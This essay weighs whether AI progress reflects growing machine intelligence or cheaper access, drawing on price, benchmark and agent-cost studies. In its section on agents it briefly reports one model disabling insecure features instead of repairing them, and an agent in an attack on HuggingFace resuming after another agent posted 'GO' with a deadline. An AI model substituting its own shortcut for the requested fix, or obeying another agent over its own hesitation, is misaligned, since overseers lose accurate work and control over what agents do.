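The price of prediction is compatible with any view of machine minds. A hospital that buys a diagnosis cares whether it is accurate, and saves the same amount whether or not the software understands disease. The economic argument is therefore easy to accept, but it isn't evidence on whether machines are getting more intelligent. It doesn't quite establish the access account either, because Mokyr's access costs apply to knowledge that somebody already has. When a program estimates whether a new patient has cancer, it may be that nobody knew the answer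 beforehand. Even if the prediction is cheap, we would still need to ask how much of the skill behind it came from people.

### Agents that finish long tasks

Stored knowledge is useful only when someone or something uses it. The agents that rebuilt Resident Evil 4 worked for days with very little help, made their own instruments and corrected their own mistakes. This kind of work became practical only recently. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a February 2026 post in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that coding agents "basically didn't work" before December 2025 and had basically worked since. In October Willison described a team that relied on highly autonomous agents and credited Fable 5 with making this possible. Their autonomy had limits. When the team had GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes from a security review, it disabled the insecure features instead of repairing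 them.

Some of the 2025 case against treating models as agents is now outdated. Farrell and colleagues pointed out that models depended on human raters and prompts, and that even the newest reasoning models regularly began from a dialogue with a user. Agents can now do much more on a single instruction, and automatic checks can sometimes replace the raters. In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi wrote that language models tend to become "hot messes" as they keep reasoning, and that making them bigger won't readily fix this. That is hard to reconcile with an agent working productively for a week, unless something outside the model keeps it on course.

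Shalizi and Farrell's fullest reply, *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, gives the outside software this role. It appeared in the Economist in October 2026, and Farrell later republished it. It draws a comparison with the singers whom the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. These singers were illiterate, yet could perform epics for hours. They had learned stock characters, phrases and situations, which they recombined as they sang, rather than memorising thousands of lines. Every performance was therefore different, which shows that a stored tradition can produce new material.

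On this view, a language model stores the patterns of almost the whole written tradition, including mathematics and computer code. Writing out intermediate reasoning lets it connect parts of that tradition that are normally far apart. An ordinary program called the harness carries out an agent's commands and reports the results, and the model continues from there. In mathematics, it can combine known ideas and submit the result to Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. In hacking, it can chain known exploits and check whether they gave it access to the target system. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, emphasises that this happens repeatedly and at enormous speed, for anyone with the budget. Farrell rejects both the idea that such a system is becoming an individual intelligence and the idea that it merely parrots people.

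The reply explains cases such as Heumann's well, in which cheap models became useful once a script flagged where their code was wrong. Shalizi and Farrell also use it to explain some strange failures. During an attack by OpenAI's agents on HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models, one agent stopped taking part, apparently after working out what the operation was. It rejoined when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Shalizi and Farrell interpret this as a shift to a different storyline, which is plausible. But people also follow orders they had doubted when someone gives them a deadline, so the episode doesn't rule out that something agent-like was involved.

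The reply also means conceding that a model and its harness together behave as if they had a goal. Shalizi argued in 2025 that a model lacks even the kind of goal a thermostat has. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and acts to close the gap. An agent does something very similar when it runs a test, reads the error and tries again until the test passes. The model alone may still have no goal, but people who use agents are using both the model and the harness.

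HowTheLightGetsIn's *Human minds are not machines* summarises Gopnik's view that people, especially children, learn by experimenting, playing and caring, while models summarise information that people generated. Agents do run experiments now, but unlike children, they keep what they find out only in their notes.

The reply has a harder time explaining how an agent chooses what to try. Feedback shows that an attempt has failed but often gives little guidance on what to try next. Suppose a proof needs five ideas out of a thousand known ones. There are about eight trillion ways to choose them, and a checker that tested a thousand combinations a second would need about 260 years to test them all. An agent that finds the right five in an afternoon must be choosing very well. Shalizi and Farrell can attribute this to the stored tradition, which records how people have connected ideas before. But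 they also say that a brilliant mathematician reaches new ideas by assembling other people's insights from distant parts of the house of intellect. If they count this as intelligence, they need to explain why a machine that does the same isn't intelligent.

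## How one efficiency gain can be described both ways, and what would separate them

In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. This fits the access account, since the accuracy stayed the same while the price fell, but the improvements behind the lower price also let someone who still had $1,000 train a better classifier than before. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) treats lower prices and higher performance as two effects of one cause.

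### Two effects of one improvement

In their model, a developer's money buys some number of arithmetic operations, which depends on the price of hardware. Those operations produce an AI model, and its performance depends on how good the training algorithm is. If *i* is the money spent, *h* converts money into operations and *a* converts operations into performance, then

performance = *a*(*h*(*i*))

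Both conversions have improved. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021. Better algorithms halved the computing needed for the ImageNet result every nine months from 2012 to 2022.

On a graph of performance against spending, better hardware and algorithms move the curve left, so that a given level of performance costs less (the access effect), and up, so that a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

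Pilz and colleagues then consider three developers: a company with a very large budget, a smaller company and an individual. Suppose a model gains some capability X once its performance passes a threshold. The large company reaches that threshold first. Further improvements let the smaller company and eventually the individual reach it too, but by then the large company's models are well past it. So capabilities spread to smaller developers, while the largest spenders can stay ahead.

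The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits from the same improvements, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, leading developers' budgets have grown greatly. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leading developers also keep many of their methods secret, which widens their lead. But customers can rent these developers' models, and anyone can download an open-weight one, so people can get a capability long before they could afford to train a model that has it.

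### The arithmetic of a sixfold gain

An invented formula makes the link between the two effects exact:

score = 10 × log₁₀(efficiency × spending)

Each tenfold increase in the quantity in brackets raises the logarithm by 1 and the score by 10 points. A developer with an efficiency of 1 and a budget of $1 million scores 60. If efficiency rises sixfold, a score of 60 costs about $167,000, one sixth of the old price. The old budget of $1 million now buys a score of 67.8, a gain of 7.8 points. If the developer also triples spending to $3 million, the total gain is 12.6 points, including 4.8 from the extra spending.

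On this curve, the sixfold fall in cost and the gain of 7.8 points describe the same improvement, because 10 × log₁₀(6) is 7.8. Counting them as separate pieces of evidence, one for each account, would be a mistake.

People in the field often switch between the two descriptions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability. Neil Thompson, who has helped to measure that reduction, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that levels of performance that were out of reach become accessible to more users each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of an innovation that cuts the cost of scoring 40% on a coding task from $10 million to $5 million, and the cost of scoring 60% from $100 million to $50 million. In his example, spending ten times as much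 raises the score by 20 percentage points. If each doubling of spending adds the same number of points, halving the cost raises the score by about 6 points for a company that keeps its budget the same.

Amodei says that companies put the savings into training smarter models and typically end up spending more. In an early-2025 essay, Epoch AI uses this pattern to argue against treating AI as a finished product. If the main task left were giving more people access to existing chatbots, better algorithms should eventually reduce spending on computing as the market filled up. Instead, spending grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved quickly. This is good evidence that buyers and investors want something beyond cheaper versions of today's chatbots. It is weaker evidence that machine intelligence is rising, because spending can also rise when people find more uses for something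 cheap.

### Whether the leaders stay ahead depends on the measure

In the formula, a developer with 100 times a rival's budget is always 20 points ahead, however efficient both become. Under other measures, the gap can shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, measure performance by pretraining loss, which in their model can approach 1.7 but never go below it. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. With their figures, the gap is widest after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, because each extra dollar brings the bigger spender less improvement. They are unsure whether this still holds when models learn from RL or from text that other models wrote, since they assume a fixed body of human text.

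*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out on which measures a small spender catches up with a large one. If a measure has a maximum, the small spender eventually catches up. If it has no maximum, the small spender usually catches up only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. The invented formula grows faster than that, so the gap lasts.

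The same systems can often be measured both ways. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so by win rate against people, everyone has caught up. But the strongest chess engines can keep getting better at beating other engines. Or suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 99.9%. They look nearly tied on a test of single steps, but on a job of 1,000 steps where any mistake ruins the result, the first model almost never succeeds and the second succeeds 37% of the time. Someone who needs single steps will see a capability that has become available to everyone, while someone who needs the whole job will see a large difference in ability. Both are right, so a report that the gap is closing or widening means little unless we know which measure it used.

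### Where the two descriptions come apart

The exact equivalence in the worked example assumes that more money could have bought the new score under the old methods, and that the efficiency gain is the same at every budget. At the old efficiency of 1, a score of 67.8 would have been possible but expensive, at $6 million.

Now suppose the old method levels off at 65, whatever the budget. A score of 67.8 was then unavailable at any price before, so its price cannot have fallen. The intelligence account fits this case better, provided the limit came from the model and not from its tools.

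It is difficult to tell whether there was such a ceiling, because hardly anyone spends a lot of money training models with an outdated method. Scher points out in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* that measuring efficiency at the frontier involves imagining that someone in 2012 had trained a vastly larger model. Researchers usually estimate the result by training small models with the old method and extrapolating.

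People also disagree about which changes count as efficiency gains. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), lists several that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'", including training on human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, and the ability to handle images. A reader replying to an earlier version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, argued that some of these can be measured as efficiency, because a small model that has them can match a larger one that doesn't. But the same reader said that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers had made possible advanced mathematics and agentic tool use that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. These positions are compatible, because a new method can make old abilities cheaper and also add abilities that the old method could not have reached.

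The size of the gain may also depend on the budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that cuts the computing required by a factor of 2 in a small training run and by a factor of 1,000 in a very large one. In the invented formula, this would be worth 3 points to a hobbyist and 30 points to the largest company. A single figure for how much cheaper AI has become would then be wrong for at least one of them. This could happen in practice, since Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important recent change in network design gave larger gains at larger scales.

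Followers' costs can also fall faster than leaders advance. Scher separates progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, which is the fall in computing needed to match a level someone has already reached. Followers know the level is possible and may know roughly how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. According to the Epoch AI essay, distillation largely produces an access effect. In the worked example, it might cut the price of a score of 60 sixfold and add nothing to the best score, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. The access account describes this very well, but it still has to explain how the leader reached 60.

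Finally, progress may feed back into the research that produces it. Many economic models of research combine all effort into one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing.

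Tadepalli assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a single task, much as in the invented formula, but they aren't interchangeable across research as a whole. Suppose research consists of ten equally long tasks, all of them necessary, and AI can do nine. If AI became free, people could all move to the tenth task, and research would go ten times as fast. Further efficiency gains wouldn't speed up research until AI could do the tenth task too. If AI could do all ten but its efficiency never improved, the same computing would have to cover more tasks. With fixed computing and staff, a self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires AI both to do more tasks and to become more efficient.

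Tadepalli's two quantities don't correspond neatly to the two accounts. If AI became better than the best human researchers at choosing what to study, that would be an efficiency gain in the model, but most supporters of the intelligence account would call it a rise in intelligence.

### Four tests

These cases suggest four questions whose answers could help to separate the accounts.

| Question | If the intelligence account is right | If the access account is right |
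|---|---|---|
| Does performance rise at a fixed price? | Yes, including on the hardest tasks that any system can do | Yes on tasks that expensive systems could already do, but progress on the hardest tasks comes mainly from spending more |
| Could an older model succeed with enough attempts? | On some tasks it keeps failing at any affordable number of attempts | It usually succeeds, at a higher cost |
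| Are the results new to human experts? | Some depend on ideas that experts had looked for and missed | Experts can trace most of them to known ideas and methods |
| Does progress quicken as AI does more research? | Yes, even with the same computing and staff | Individual tasks get faster, but other bottlenecks hold back the overall pace |

Whether scores rise at a fixed price is the easiest question to answer with existing data. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares the trend in test scores before and after controlling for the cost of running the test. If scores didn't rise at all at a fixed price, every improvement would require more spending, which would count heavily against the intelligence account. A rise would be less damaging to the access account, because a gain of 7.8 points on the same budget can also be described as a sixfold fall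 in cost. It would count against that account only if it extended to tasks that no earlier budget could have managed. Cheaper chips would also have to be ruled out as the cause, since they increase what a dollar buys even when the models stay the same.

Giving models repeated attempts at a problem is a more direct test of whether an ability is new. Suppose an older model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a newer one solves it half the time. If an attempt costs the same with either model and a reliable checker picks out the successes, the expected cost of a solution has fallen 500-fold. The older model could already solve the problem, which counts against the claim that the newer one gained an ability. If the older model never succeeds, that counts against the claim that the newer one only made an existing ability cheaper to use.

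However, no successes in 1,000 attempts rules out only success rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. "Enough attempts" must also mean a number someone could pay for, because a program that typed at random would eventually write out any proof. A difference in price on a short task can also become a difference in what is possible on a long one. If a job has ten steps as hard as this problem, and the checker can test only the finished job, the newer model succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, while the older model succeeds once in 10³⁰, which is more attempts than any budget could cover.

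Novelty is harder to judge. If apparent discoveries usually turn out to be known results in new wording, that counts against the intelligence account. But a new result does not by itself refute the access account, since Shalizi and Farrell expect models to produce new things by recombining old ones. The most informative cases are problems that experts had failed to solve after years of work, despite knowing all the relevant ideas. If a machine solves one, easier access to those ideas can't explain why it succeeded where the experts failed. A supporter of the access account could reply that the machine tried far more combinations, which we could check by counting its attempts.

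The question about the pace of research will probably take longest to answer, because companies are adding computing power and staff at the same time as they hand more work to AI. If AI came to do most of the research and progress didn't quicken after allowing for those additions, that would count against the strongest form of the intelligence account, in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. The machines could still be intelligent, because the remaining ideas might be harder to find. A sustained acceleration with the same computing power and staff would count against Vinding's Model 2, in which many other bottlenecks limit growth. By Tadepalli's analysis, though, falling costs would have to be part of the cause. That analysis leaves out the computing power researchers use for experiments, where a supporter of Model 2 would expect one of the first bottlenecks.

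## What prices and test scores show

Token prices alone can't show whether performance rises at a fixed price, because models differ in how many tokens they use. The total cost of running a test is more useful. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, calculates more than 250 of these totals.

The team used the Internet Archive to recover old price pages from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The pages cover April 2024 to November 2025, and the team took the lowest price available for each model. The scores and the number of tokens each model used came from Epoch AI's benchmark records. A model that used two million tokens at $5 per million would cost $10 to run. If its price later fell to $3 per million, the new cost of $6 would count as a second observation.

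Three benchmarks had enough data. GPQA-Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions, AIME, used here in a mock version, is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real software. Coverage is uneven, with 138 bills from 93 models for GPQA-Diamond and only 21 bills from 19 models for SWE-bench Verified.

### The same score for less money

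Gundlach and colleagues first dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a careful buyer would have no reason to choose it. They then fitted a straight-line relationship to the remaining, price-efficient models:

log(price) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × logit(score) + *b*₂ × time

The logit of a score *Y* is ln(*Y*/(1 − *Y*)). It is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%, so each extra percentage point raises the logit by more as scores approach 100%. The *b*₁ term accounts for better models costing more, so *b*₂ is the yearly change in price among models with the same score.

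On GPQA-Diamond, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On AIME it fell 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7-fold, but it rests on only 13 observations and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means the price rose, so these data can't rule out that software repair got no cheaper. When the sample includes every model, the estimates fall to 3.8-fold for GPQA-Diamond, 7.0-fold for AIME and 1.6-fold for SWE-bench Verified. Companies build some models for speed or for other kinds of work, so a model that is expensive for its score on one test may be good value for other uses.

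A price can fall because the provider accepts a smaller profit margin, because chips improve, or because the model needs less computation to reach the same score. Open-weight models help separate these causes because anyone can run them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. Among price-efficient open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and Gundlach and colleagues credit the remaining factor of about 3.2 to algorithms. They interpret the difference between the open-weight trend and the overall trend, a factor of about 1.2, as growing competition among closed models.

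The same calculation for AIME gives almost the same figure for algorithms, 3.3, but leaves a factor of 2.5 for competition, which is a lot to attribute to shrinking profit margins. Closed models may have become efficient at mathematics faster than open ones did, and that difference would appear as competition in this calculation. The algorithms figure also includes better training data and distillation, so the threefold gain contains both new methods and cheap copies of what a stronger model could already do.

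Prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. The team sorted models into bands by GPQA score and followed the cheapest models in each. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. This fits the access account well, since it means that performance near the frontier becomes cheap soon after someone reaches it. But one rate shouldn't be applied to every band, because someone whose work needs only a weak model saw prices fall by less than half in a year.

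### The best score for more money

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues explain how this can happen while tokens get cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

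The range of 3 to 18 is wide partly because so few models set records. The frontier sample has seven observations for GPQA-Diamond and five for each of the other two benchmarks. The direction is still consistent with the market in November 2025, when open-weight models offered most of the best deals at low and middle prices on GPQA-Diamond, while closed models made the fewest errors.

A buyer could therefore see both trends in one year. Suppose running the best model on a test costs $10 in January. A year later, at the GPQA rate, the same score costs about $2, while the new best score costs at least $30. The old capability has become more accessible, but anyone who always wants the best pays at least three times as much. These prices don't show whether the extra spending caused the improvement, because the best model might have improved almost as much without it. To find out, we need a comparison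 that holds spending fixed.

### Holding the price fixed

The second analysis turns the first around and asks how fast scores rose. Gundlach and colleagues fitted two versions, one that ignores price and one that allows for it:

logit(score) = *a* + *b* × time

logit(score) = *a* + *b* × time + *c* × log(price)

In the first version, *b* is the overall yearly trend. In the second, it is the yearly trend among models with equal bills. If adding price to the equation sharply reduces *b*, much of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending.

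| Sample | GPQA-Diamond | AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-efficient models | 1.30 → 0.68 | 2.6 → 2.2 | 1.1 → 0.89 |
| All models | 0.96 → 0.59 | 2.6 → 2.0 | 0.83 → 0.81 |
| Record-setting models | 1.00 → 1.00 | 2.5 → 3.3 | 1.0 → 0.77 |

*Yearly rise in the logit of the score, before and after allowing for price.*

Among price-efficient models, adding the control cuts the GPQA trend by nearly half, from a yearly rise of 1.30 in log-odds to 0.68. A model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. The AIME trend changes much less. From the same start, a model would reach 93% at the rate estimated without the control and 90% at the rate estimated with it.

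Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and software gained more from reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without directly raising its inference costs. Extra spending explains less of the trend on AIME than on GPQA-Diamond because prices rose more slowly on AIME. The two equations imply that they rose only about a quarter as fast, measured on a logarithmic scale. The reason can't be that money does little for mathematics, since the same proportional increase in price goes with a much larger gain on AIME than on GPQA-Diamond (the price coefficients are 1.5 and 0.57).

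Results under a spending cap look similar. The best GPQA score available below a given price levelled off, while a cap barely changed the rate of improvement on AIME. In one case, a model that cost $0.10 to run matched the result a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier. That tenfold price drop is far faster than the fitted trend, so it is better treated as a single case than as a typical rate.

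The results for the record-setting models seem different, but they are weak evidence. Controlling for price makes no difference on GPQA-Diamond, but there are only seven of these models, and time alone accounts for 97% of the variation in their scores, which leaves almost nothing for price to explain. On AIME, the same analysis with five observations gives a negative coefficient on price, which would implausibly mean that higher prices make models worse at mathematics.

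The main sample gives some support to both accounts. Nearly half of the GPQA trend went along with bigger bills, which fits the access account, while the other half and about 85% of the AIME trend remained at a fixed price, which fits the intelligence account. Neither share is a clean measure of its cause. A larger model costs more to run and may also reason better, so holding price fixed removes some real gains in ability along with the effect of longer answers. But the fixed-price trend also includes the gain from cheaper chips.

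Another difficulty is that a higher score at the old price and a lower price for the old score can be two descriptions of the same improvement. The fixed-price trend still rules out the crudest version of the access account, in which scores rise only because people pay more. To rule out more than that, we need to know whether the new scores were available before at any price.

### Why an earlier study found steeper falls

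Price falls of 5- to 10-fold a year are small compared with an earlier, much-quoted estimate. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. They took a score that a record-setting model had reached, listed each later model that matched it at a new lowest price, and fitted a trend to those prices. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it appeared in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 cost $0.12 and did considerably better on GPQA-Diamond. The fitted trend for GPT-4's level of performance on that test is a 40-fold fall each year.

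Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower because they counted the tokens each model used, studied a later period, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The first reason probably explains only part of the gap. Cottier's team compared prices per token but excluded reasoning models, for which that comparison would be most misleading. They also checked six of their trends against the cost of running the whole test. The two measures differed most in a trend where the token price fell 400-fold per year, but the cost of running the test still fell 200-fold per year.

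The evidence does not fit the second reason well, which is Gundlach and colleagues' suggestion that prices may have fallen unusually fast when the technology was very new. The earlier data run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 work, and the fastest falls came late in that period. When Cottier's team used only data from January 2024 onwards, the median price decline increased from 50-fold to 200-fold.

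The remaining factors are coverage and, probably, the choice of starting point. A record-setting model is usually expensive, so a trend that begins with one includes the steep discount that follows when competitors catch up. The price of a model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's GPQA score fell from $6.00 per million tokens in June 2024 to $0.18 in February 2025, a 33-fold drop in under eight months. Converting that drop to a yearly rate assumes that prices will keep falling as fast. Epoch AI accepted trends based on as few as four prices and cautioned that the fastest trends might not last.

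Prices fall much more slowly when performance is not held fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked token prices by market tier from 2020 to 2026 and found that they halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. At those rates, prices fell only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Economy models are far better in 2026 than they were in 2023, and customers in that tier got much of the gain as better answers rather than lower prices.

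### When a lower cost means a new ability

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's cost-of-pass, the expected price of one correct answer, including the price of failed attempts. This is infinite if the model never succeeds. To avoid infinities, the paper adds a human expert as an option, assumes the expert solves nearly every problem at a known wage, and uses the cheapest option for each problem.

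This makes the measure sensitive to whether a model can solve a problem at all. On AIME 2024, the average cost per problem was $14.01 when the choice was between GPT-4o and an expert. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cut it to $2.85, even though o1's tokens cost much more. GPT-4o failed so many problems that the expert had to do most of the work, and o1 took over much of that work. The same result can be described as a roughly fivefold fall in cost or as a gain in capability, since o1 solved problems that GPT-4o couldn't.

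From May 2024 to February 2025, the lowest cost-of-pass halved every 7.1 months on AIME 2024 and every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. That is about a 3-fold fall per year on AIME 2024 and a 25-fold fall on MATH-500. Erol and colleagues also tested whether buyers could have got similar savings by using existing models differently. Asking a model the same question three or four times and taking the most common answer saved nothing on any of their six datasets. Having a model revise its own answers lowered the cost on two datasets, but on neither of the hard mathematics sets. The savings in mathematics came mainly from reasoning models, so the model seems to have mattered more there than how people ran it.

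If every new model did the same things more cheaply, the cost of reaching a fixed score would fully describe progress. In a note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) says this condition must hold for us to rely on that single number, and sees some reason to think it doesn't. New models appear to reach some scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any cost.

The best evidence for this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave three generations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same tools and very large token budgets. They split the improvement between generations into three parts: reach (the share of tasks a model solved in at least two separate runs), efficiency (the number of output tokens it needed for a task it could solve), and reliability (how often it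 solved such a task).

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, which covered software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and hacking. Reliability improved on five. Newer models used significantly fewer tokens on four, but not clearly fewer on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Newer models attempt harder problems, which take longer, but the result held when the team compared efficiency only on tasks that every model could solve.

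Increasing the token budget on FrontierMath from one million to ten million raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied a lot between models. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving. This pattern resembles the invented case in which the old method stops at a score of 65 however much anyone spends, and it supports the intelligence account better than any of the price trends do.

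This evidence isn't conclusive. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Each model had ten runs at each problem, so an older model that could solve a problem once in a hundred runs would probably have failed all ten. A different harness might also have helped it. McFadyen and colleagues counted tokens, whose price differs between models, so their results don't translate directly into dollars.

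### What an hour of an agent's work costs

The argument about cost gets harder when agents work for hours instead of answering short test questions. METR's measurements show that the time horizon of the best models has grown exponentially. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked how much of this growth came from higher spending, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* Over seven years, models had become about 4,000 times larger, and the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains had offset some of the added cost, but nobody had published how much.

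Ord proposed calculating an hourly rate for agents by dividing the cost of running a model on a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the number of hours a person would need for that task. By this measure, the total cost of a task can rise without the agent becoming less competitive with a human wage. For example, if time horizons and costs both triple each year, the hourly rate stays the same.

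To estimate these rates, Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against spending for several models. Every model's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. The hourly rate is lowest at what Ord calls the sweet spot, where returns start to diminish. Rates at the sweet spot ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

Models cost much more per hour on tasks near the limit of their ability. On 45-minute tasks, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour, or roughly $10 a task, compared with $90 a task for a person. On two-hour tasks it cost $120 an hour, the same as the person. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, and half of its attempts failed. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, so Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising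 exponentially, and that practical uses would fall further and further behind METR's headline trend.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached a very different estimate, that models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. At Ord's wage of $120 an hour, that would be $3.60 for a task that takes a person an hour. If the estimate covers a single attempt and spotting a failure costs little, each success would cost about 6% of what a person would, which is still a large saving.

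METR's own experience is closer to Redwood's figure. In episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026), David Rein of METR said the longer runs cost no more than a tenth of what a qualified person would charge. METR was then limiting models to around 8 million tokens. Rein did not have exact costs to hand, partly because providers discount text that a model has already processed, but he fully expected very long tasks to become expensive at some point.

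The two sides disagree partly because they look at different points on the curve. Grok 4 cost about 0.3% of the human wage at its sweet spot and 11% at the start of its plateau, so an estimate of 3% falls between two of Ord's figures for the same model. The OpenAI models are the outliers, and they puzzled Ord. METR had estimated their prices from those of an older model, o1, and Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower.

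Ord's claim about the trend is therefore much less well supported than the claim that the last stretch of a model's time horizon costs far more than the first. Ord compared a handful of models without plotting their costs against release dates or calculating a correlation. For typical METR tasks, the evidence favours Redwood and Rein on the current ratio of agent cost to human cost, but one ratio can't show whether agents are getting cheaper or more expensive relative to people.

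If the ratio of model cost to human cost held steady as time horizons grew, the longer horizons would owe little to higher spending per hour of work. The case for rising intelligence depends on this. At 3% of human cost, a model with a one-hour time horizon would cost $3.60 to run on a one-hour task, and a later model with a four-hour horizon would cost $14.40 on a four-hour task. The cost of human labor would also quadruple. If the model's hourly cost rose with its time horizon, as Ord suspects, part of METR's trend would reflect willingness to pay.

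Even in that case, high costs might be temporary. Replying to Ord on inference costs, Epoch AI points out that users do pay them every time, but that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. In Gundlach's highest band, the cost of question-answering fell 31-fold per year. At that rate, an agent that costs as much as an engineer when it first appears would cost a tenth as much after about eight months, though nobody has shown that agents' work gets cheaper at the same pace.

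### Prices in the second half of 2026

*Expenditure Horizon* (METR, July 2026) introduced a measure that compares people and AI agents at every budget. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve equal improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible, starting from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that a further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave agents more than $10,000 to spend on improving the record. Their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,000, so even the best agent had found only about a 1.2% improvement at the point where a person spending the same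 amount would have matched it.

Cheaper tokens would have changed little. Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, and METR judged that even a large saving would barely change the horizon, because the agents' progress had flattened out. The choice of model did make a difference. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains turned out to be noise when METR tested their final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains. Since the older models made none on this problem at any price METR tried, the improvement is hard to describe as a fall in cost. The comparison involves only six runs, though, and METR could not rule out that developers had trained the newer models on NanoGPT.

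A horizon of $3,000 and a cost ratio of 3% can both be right because the tasks differ. METR's usual tasks have a definite end, so an agent succeeds if it gets there at low cost. The speedrun has no end, and contributors had already spent more than a year removing the obvious inefficiencies. A person who keeps having ideas therefore eventually overtakes an agent that has run out of them. METR also measured agents working alone, which leaves out the most common arrangement, in which a person works with an agent.

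Token prices at the frontier fell in these months. Fable 5.2 set its November record on the Epoch Capabilities Index at prices 20% below those of Fable 5. A lower token price doesn't guarantee a lower bill, but the release suggests that the best model doesn't always have to cost more than the one before it. Gundlach's data end a year earlier, in a period when the frontier became more expensive on all three benchmarks, so the 3- to 18-fold rise is a poor guide to what the best model will cost next.

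## Computing power, better methods and imitation as sources of progress

Training a model to a given standard can get cheaper because chips improve, because developers find better methods, or because a developer copies another that has already reached that standard. Better methods matter most to the dispute between the two accounts. They are also the hardest to measure, since companies usually improve their methods and enlarge their training runs at the same time.

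### Separating better methods from bigger training runs

Estimates of algorithmic progress start from a set of models whose performance, training compute and release date someone knows or can guess. Ho and colleagues, whose work underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumed that

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

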